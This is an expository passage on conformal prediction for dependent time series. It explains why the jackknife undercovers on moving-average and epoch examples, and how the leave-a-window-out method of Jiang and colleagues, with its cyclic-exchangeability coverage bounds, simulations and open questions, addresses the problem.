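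Steinberger and Leeb (2018), in *Conditional predictive inference for high-dimensional stable algorithms*, obtain coverage close to the target conditional on the training sample. They assume that the errors around the true regression function are independent of the predictors and have a bounded density. The number of coefficients can grow in proportion to the sample size. The estimates then do not converge, but no single observation has much influence on a forecast. Splitting the sample makes the interval much longer in this setting. With 0.4 coefficients per observation and errors of $\pm1$, the 95 per cent leave-one-out interval has a length of about 4.7, compared with about 9 for an interval that uses half the sample for calibration.

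### Jackknife+ and the factor of two

The jackknife+ guarantees coverage without deletion stability. Let $R_i=|Y_i-\hat\mu_{-i}(X_i)|$ be the leave-one-out errors. The interval runs

- from the $\lfloor\alpha(n+1)\rfloor$-th smallest of the values $\hat\mu_{-i}(X_{n+1})-R_i$
- to the $\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$-th smallest of the values $\hat\mu_{-i}(X_{n+1})+R_i$.

In the earlier exaggerated example, a method forecasts 0 from $n-1$ observations and 10 from $n$. The jackknife+ never uses the bad forecast of 10, so its interval is centred on 0.

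The guarantee of $1-2\alpha$ comes from a tournament. For each pair among the $n+1$ points, fit the rule without either of them, and let the point with the larger error win. If the new outcome falls outside the interval, the new point has won at least $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$ of its $n$ contests, so it has failed to win at most $\alpha(n+1)-1$. Suppose $s$ points have records this good. They play $s(s-1)/2$ contests among themselves, and each contest has at least one non-winner. Therefore

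$$\frac{s(s-1)}2\le s\big(\alpha(n+1)-1\big),\qquad\text{so}\quad s<2\alpha(n+1).$$

Since the points are exchangeable, the new one is among these $s$ with probability below $2\alpha$.

Barber and colleagues construct an artificial example in which coverage is close to $1-2\alpha$, so the factor of two cannot be removed in general. With deletion stability, the factor essentially disappears. *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods* (2023) connects this result to coverage given the training sample. A more cautious variant, the jackknife-minmax, starts from the smallest and largest leave-one-out forecasts. It guarantees $1-\alpha$ coverage without stability, but its intervals are usually too wide.

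Amann, Leeb and Steinberger (2025), in *Uncertainty quantification via cross-validation and its variants under algorithmic stability*, prove that the jackknife and jackknife+ are equivalent in large samples if the fit is stable. They show that the jackknife essentially requires stability, and they prefer the jackknife+ because it keeps its average guarantee when stability fails. All these results assume that an old point and the new one are interchangeable.

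### A moving average on which the jackknife fails

Jiang and colleagues simulate a series of vectors with $d$ coordinates,

$$X_i=\omega_{i-1}+\omega_i,\qquad Y_i=X_{i+1}=\omega_i+\omega_{i+1},$$

where the coordinates of the shocks $\omega_i$ are independent standard normal variables. The task is to forecast the next vector from the current one. Pairs $(X_i,Y_i)$ three or more periods apart are independent. The forecaster has 200 observations and averages the outcomes of the two nearest neighbours. Since the outcome is a vector, the score is the length of the error vector and the prediction set is a ball.

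Consecutive vectors $X_i$ and $X_{i+1}$ share a shock, so each coordinate of their difference has variance 2, compared with 4 for vectors further apart, which share no shock. When $d$ is large, the squared distance is close to $2d$ between consecutive vectors and $4d$ between all others, so a vector's nearest neighbours are the ones next to it in time.

An old point $i$ has one such neighbour on each side. With $i$ left out, the error is

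$$Y_i-\tfrac12(Y_{i-1}+Y_{i+1})=\tfrac12(\omega_i+\omega_{i+1}-\omega_{i-1}-\omega_{i+2}),$$

which has variance 1 in each coordinate. The new point has only a past neighbour, so its second neighbour is some unrelated period $j$. Its error is

$$Y_{n+1}-\tfrac12(Y_n+Y_j)=\omega_{n+2}+\tfrac12\omega_{n+1}-\tfrac12\omega_n-\tfrac12Y_j,$$

with variance $1+\tfrac14+\tfrac14+\tfrac12=2$.

The jackknife thus measures errors on an easier task. The forecast for an old point uses $Y_{i+1}$, which contains the shock to be predicted, $\omega_{i+1}$, but no observation contains the corresponding shock $\omega_{n+2}$ for the new point.

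In high dimensions this ruins coverage, because the lengths of the error vectors hardly vary. Leave-one-out errors have length close to $\sqrt d$ and the new error has length close to $\sqrt{2d}$, so the ball is almost always too small. With $d=200$, coverage is practically zero. In one dimension, the nearest neighbours of both old and new points are mostly unrelated periods, so the jackknife does well. In the simulations, with 1,000 trials per setting, jackknife coverage got worse as the dimension rose, while split conformal coverage stayed near 90 per cent.

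A scalar outcome does not solve the problem if there are many predictors. Suppose the forecaster predicts only the first coordinate of $Y_{n+1}$ from all $d$ coordinates of $X_{n+1}$. The half-width of the 90 per cent interval is then about 1.645, but the new error has variance 2, so coverage is about 76 per cent. The jackknife+ interval is nearly the same, because at most two of its 200 leave-one-out forecasts for the new point differ from the full-sample forecast. Its coverage is also about 76 per cent, which is below even the 80 per cent that the jackknife+ guarantees for exchangeable data.

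The fit in this example has deletion stability, because removing a random observation has only a 1 per cent chance of changing the new forecast. The failure comes from the step that treats old and new points as interchangeable.

The jackknife does even worse with the earlier successor-seeking rule, which forecasts 10 instead of 0 when a point's successor is missing from the sample. Removing any one observation leaves the new forecast at 10, so the rule is perfectly stable under deletion. But all the leave-one-out errors except the last are at most 1, so with 19 or more observations a 90 per cent jackknife interval never contains the outcome.

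EnbPI can have the same weakness, because most bootstrap samples that miss a given period still contain at least one of its neighbours. Its theory avoids the problem by assuming consistent models.

### Leaving out a window

The leave-a-window-out method (LWO) makes each old point resemble the new one by removing its immediate future. For a window length $\tau$:

1. For each $k\le n$, fit a rule $\hat\mu_k$ to all observations except $k,k+1,\dots,k+\tau$. Near the end of the series, where fewer than $\tau$ observations follow $k$, remove those that exist.
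2. Compute the score $s_k=|Y_k-\hat\mu_k(X_k)|$.
3. Fit $\hat\mu$ to all $n$ observations.
4. Return $\hat\mu(X_{n+1})$ plus or minus the $\lceil(1-\alpha)n\rceil$-th smallest score.

With $\tau=0$, this is the jackknife, apart from a slightly different rank. It needs the same number of fits. The predictors may include past outcomes, and other scores can replace the absolute residual.

The method keeps the observations before $k$ because the recent past is also available when predicting the new point. In the moving-average example, only an old point's future neighbour is removed, so its error has variance 2, the same as the new point's error. Removing both neighbours would raise the variance to 3 and make the balls too large.

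Split conformal prediction also has an error variance of 3 in this example, because its model is fitted to the first half of the series, which contains no neighbours of the new point. Its coverage is correct, since nearly all its calibration errors have the same variance, but its forecasts are worse. In high dimensions the LWO radius is $\sqrt{2/3}$ times the split conformal radius, or about 18 per cent smaller. Jiang and colleagues found that LWO balls were smaller than split conformal balls in every dimension they simulated. In low dimensions, where the jackknife still had reasonable coverage, the LWO balls were about as small as the jackknife's.

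### Joining the ends of the series

The coverage proof relies on cyclic exchangeability, the invariance under cyclic shifts that gives block permutations their exact coverage. Most series lack this property because a cyclic shift joins the last observation to the first. Jiang and colleagues therefore add $\tau$ artificial points after the new observation, in the proof only, to connect the end of the series to its start.

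We can fit the moving average on such a circle exactly by arranging $n+1+\tau$ independent shocks in a circle and adding each to the next. The $n+1$ real pairs $(X_i,Y_i)$ involve $n+3$ different shocks, so two artificial points are enough to keep the two ends of the real series from sharing a shock.

The proof also needs deletion stability for blocks. When a block of $\ell$ consecutive positions is placed at random along the training series, possibly starting before the first observation, removing the observations in it must change the new score by at most $t$ with probability at least $1-\nu$. For $k$ nearest neighbours, $t=0$ and $\nu=k\ell/n$, since each neighbour lies in the block for at most $\ell$ of the $n$ placements. For ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, $\nu=0$ and $t$ is at most a constant times $\log(n/(n-\ell))$ under standard boundedness conditions.

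With a symmetric fit and an exact circle, the argument runs as follows.

1. Give each of the $n+1+\tau$ points on the circle a score, fitting the rule without that point and the $\tau$ points after it. Rotating the data rotates the scores, so every position is equally likely to hold one of the largest.
2. For the new point, the $\tau$ points after it are the artificial ones. The fit therefore uses exactly the $n$ real observations, and the score is the error the forecaster will make.
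3. For an old point, the circular fit also includes the new point and the artificial ones, which the forecaster doesn't have. LWO therefore removes a further block of $\tau+1$ points.
4. Rotate the circle until the old point is in the position of the new one. The extra deletion is now a block missing from the training series. By block stability with $\ell=\tau+1$, at most a share $\nu$ of the scores change by more than $t$ on average.
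5. Markov's inequality costs $2\sqrt\nu$, as with i.i.d. data. Ignoring the scores of the new and artificial points costs at most $(\tau+1)/n$.

LWO intervals widened by $t$ at each end therefore have coverage of at least

$$1-\alpha-2\sqrt\nu-\frac{\tau+1}n.$$

The circular scores are only cyclically exchangeable, although Jiang and colleagues call them exchangeable. Cyclic exchangeability is enough for the first step, which compares positions one at a time.

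With two nearest neighbours, 200 observations and $\tau=5$, $\nu$ is 0.06 and the bound guarantees only 38 per cent coverage for a 90 per cent interval. Reducing the permitted loss of coverage to five percentage points would take nearly 20,000 observations. The bound explains why the method works, but it is too loose to use for calibrating the intervals.

### Dependence that fades gradually

Most series do not fit on a circle exactly. Let $\gamma_\tau$ be the smallest total variation distance between the real series of $n+1$ points and the first $n+1$ points of any cyclically exchangeable sequence of length $n+1+\tau$. Jiang and colleagues call this the cyclic embedding coefficient. The coverage of the widened interval is then at least

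$$1-\alpha-\gamma_\tau-\frac{\tau+1}n-2\sqrt{\nu+\gamma_\tau}.$$

The first $\gamma_\tau$ accounts for the error from replacing the real series with a circular one. The second appears because the fit is stable on the real series, but the proof requires it to be stable on the circular series.

To bound $\gamma_\tau$ for a stationary series, they draw the artificial points from the distribution of a middle stretch given the $\tau$ observations on either side. This gives

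$$\gamma_\tau\le2\beta(\tau+1)+2\beta^*(\tau)+\frac{4\tau}{n+\tau+1}.$$

The first term accounts for dependence between the two ends of the real series. The coefficient $\beta^*(\tau)$ measures how far the observations before a stretch of length $\tau$ are from being independent of those after it, given that stretch. It is zero for a Markov chain. The last term accounts for rotations that put the join too close to an end of the sequence for the comparison to work.

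For a two-state Markov chain with $\beta(\tau)=\tfrac12\cdot0.8^\tau$, 1,000 observations and a perfectly stable fit ($\nu=0$), the window that minimizes this bound has $\tau=17$. The bound then allows a coverage loss of 69 percentage points, compared with about 3 for split conformal prediction under the same mixing coefficients. With a million observations, the allowed loss falls to 2.9 points. Much of the difference between the two methods' bounds comes from the square root, which makes the allowed loss shrink roughly like $1/\sqrt n$ rather than $1/n$.

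A second theorem drops $\beta^*$ and so covers β-mixing series that are not close to Markov. It uses switch coefficients, which Barber and Pananjady had expected to be useful for conformal methods other than split. The price is a stronger condition, because the fit must also be stable when a block is already missing. The interval widened by $3t$ then loses at most

$$5\sqrt{\nu+\frac{2\tau+2}n+2\beta(\tau+1)}.$$

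### Simulations with five forecasting models

Jiang and colleagues tested LWO with $\tau=5$ on 200 observations of the 50-coordinate moving average. They ran 500 trials each for ridge regression, ten nearest neighbours, a random forest, kernel regression and a small neural network.

LWO had coverage close to 90 per cent with all five models. The jackknife fell short with several of them, most clearly with ridge regression, nearest neighbours and kernel regression. Split conformal prediction also had coverage close to 90 per cent, but its prediction balls were considerably larger. Five hundred trials are too few to detect a shortfall of one percentage point. The neural network has not been proven stable, so the theory does not guarantee LWO's good coverage with it.

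A second simulation has a single outcome and a model chosen to exploit the jackknife's weakness. The series consists of epochs of random length $K$, with a mean of 20 periods. Within an epoch, the predictor stays constant and the outcomes are normal with mean $K$ and variance 1. The fitted rule counts the training observations with the same predictor value and forecasts the outcome from this count.

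For an old point, the training data contain nearly the whole epoch, so the count almost determines $K$ and the error is little more than the noise. The new point's epoch is still running, and the number of periods it has left is random, with a mean of 19 and a standard deviation of 19.5. The count includes none of these remaining periods. If the rule uses the count as its forecast, the jackknife half-width is about 2.3 and the interval covers less than 10 per cent of outcomes. A correct interval around the same forecast needs a half-width of about 45.

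Jiang and colleagues report that, with 1,000 observations, the jackknife severely undercovers for most of their five models. LWO reduces the mismatch by hiding the later part of an old point's epoch. But the window has to be long, because an epoch outlasts a window of 20 further periods about a third of the time, and the observations beyond the window then still reveal part of the epoch's length.

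They also compared LWO with a wider range of methods on a moving average of order 10, again with 50 coordinates and 200 observations.

| Method | Result on the moving average of order 10 |
|---|---|
| LWO | close to the target, with smaller balls than the more conservative methods in most cases |
| Split conformal, with or without local adjustment | generally reliable coverage |
| Split conformal with blocks of 10 | reliable, typically somewhat conservative |
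| Aggregate of many random splits | too little coverage with most models |
| Cross-validation with 5 folds | can be conservative |
| Cross-validation with 100 folds | too little coverage, like the jackknife |
| KOWCPI | often competitive, but uneven across models |

The cross-validation results are consistent with the explanation above. With 100 folds, each fit leaves out only two observations, so most of a point's neighbours remain in the training data. With five folds, each fit leaves out 40 observations, so the errors are larger than those of the full-sample model.

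### Road traffic and solar power

The real data are hourly road occupancy rates from the San Francisco Bay Area and solar power output measured every ten minutes in Alabama. Jiang and colleagues cut each series into separate stretches, 100 observations long for traffic and 300 for solar power, and forecast one step ahead from the latest 24 values. They used $\tau=20$ throughout.

The jackknife failed most clearly on solar power with nearest neighbours, where its coverage was well below 90 per cent and LWO brought coverage close to the target. On the traffic data, the jackknife was generally competitive but fell short with a tree-based model. LWO was more consistent across models, and its intervals were often narrower than those of split conformal prediction. For traffic, each LWO score comes from a model trained on at least 79 observations, compared with 50 for the split model.

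Some of the other methods were also competitive. Local adjustment often made split conformal intervals narrower. KOWCPI could produce short intervals, but their coverage was sometimes too low. Distributional conformal prediction was generally conservative. Conformalised quantile regression, which adjusts estimated upper and lower quantiles, had stable coverage but sometimes wide intervals.

These experiments test practical performance more than they test the theorems. Three hundred solar readings cover about two days, so the cycle of day and night makes stationarity doubtful. The window is also shorter than the 24 lags, so an observation just beyond it shares some predictor values with the point left out, and its predictors even include the outcome to be forecast. If the values are continuous, this overlap alone makes the coverage bound vacuous unless $\tau$ is at least 24.

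### Deletion stability and convergence stability

The jackknife can fail under deletion stability, which limits only the influence of an observation chosen at random. This is consistent with the 2025 result of Qu and colleagues, who need neither blocks nor windows for a stationary, ergodic series but require the fit to have convergence stability. Under that condition, every observation loses its influence, including the one that follows a point in time.

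With $k\ge2$ nearest neighbours in the high-dimensional moving average, the variance of the leave-one-out error is $2-2/k$ in each coordinate, and that of the new error is 2. The gap closes as $k$ grows, because the next period's outcome has a weight of only $1/k$ in the forecast. For $k=10$ and 50 coordinates, the variances are 1.8 and 2, and a nominal 90 per cent ball covers about 76 per cent of outcomes. Deletion stability is misleading here, because its measure $\nu=k/n$ is smaller for two neighbours than for ten, although the jackknife does much worse with two.

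Full conformal prediction can fail in the same way when the fit does not converge. With three neighbours, each point in the augmented sample is its own nearest neighbour, and its other two are those from the two-neighbour example. Every residual, including the new one, is therefore two thirds of the corresponding error in that example. The new residual is again too large, so the interval has the same poor coverage.

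The number of predictors matters in least-squares regression, where a forecast is a weighted sum of past outcomes. In the moving average with $p$ coordinates, the following period's outcome has an average weight of about $p/(2n)$ in the forecast for an old point. With 200 observations, this is 12.5 per cent for 50 predictors, which explains why the jackknife failed even with ridge regression, and 0.25 per cent for one predictor. If the number of predictors is fixed, the weight shrinks to zero as the series grows, and the leave-one-out errors approach the same ideal errors as in Qu and colleagues' proof.

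Convergence to a fixed function implies deletion stability, because if the forecasts from $n$ and $n-1$ observations both approach the same function, they approach each other. Steinberger and Leeb point this out for i.i.d. data. The converse is false, as the table shows.

| Fitting method | Deletion stability | Convergence stability | Jackknife coverage on a short-memory stationary series |
|---|---|---|---|
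| Least squares, fixed number of predictors | yes | yes | tends to the target |
| Two nearest neighbours | yes | no | can collapse |
| Successor-seeking rule | yes | no | zero |
| Always forecasting $\sin(\log n)$ | yes | no | tends to the target |

The last row shows that convergence stability is sufficient but not necessary. At any given sample size, the forecast in that row is nearly the same for old and new points, so their errors remain comparable.

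Leaving out a window therefore makes little difference for a forecaster who fits a small regression to a long series. It is more useful for nearest neighbours and other local methods, and for models with many coefficients relative to the sample size.

### Open questions

Jiang and colleagues ask whether a modification of LWO similar to the jackknife+ could guarantee coverage without stability. One candidate, suggested by the tournament argument, replaces the leave-one-out forecasts and errors in the jackknife+ formula with $\hat\mu_k(X_{n+1})$ and $s_k$ from LWO. On the circle, each pair of points competes using a fit that omits both points and the $\tau$ points after each. Rotation does not change the tournament's rules, so every position is equally likely to have an unusually good record. When the new point competes with an old point $k$, the fit is exactly $\hat\mu_k$.

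The new point also has $\tau$ contests against artificial points, whose results the forecaster cannot see. Allowing for these in the count gives coverage of at least

$$1-2\alpha-\frac{2\tau}{n+1+\tau}-\gamma_\tau.$$

This requires a symmetric fit, but it doesn't require stability or widening the intervals. For the moving average with 200 observations, $\tau=5$ and a 90 per cent target, the guaranteed coverage is 75 per cent, compared with 38 per cent from the stability bound for two neighbours.

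A second open question is whether windows can be combined with cross-validation or with the jackknife+-after-bootstrap. Either would reduce the number of model fits, which is $n+1$ for LWO and can be too many for a large neural network.

Choosing $\tau$ is the main practical difficulty. Jiang and colleagues recommend a window at least as long as the dependence is expected to last, based on knowledge of the subject, autocorrelations or a comparison of a few candidate lengths. If the window is too short, the fit still uses some information from the future. If it is too long, the fit loses data that the final model will have. They have no coverage guarantee for a window chosen from the data. Autocorrelations can also be misleading, because in the epoch example the right window depends on how the model uses the predictors as well as on how quickly the series' dependence on its past fades.
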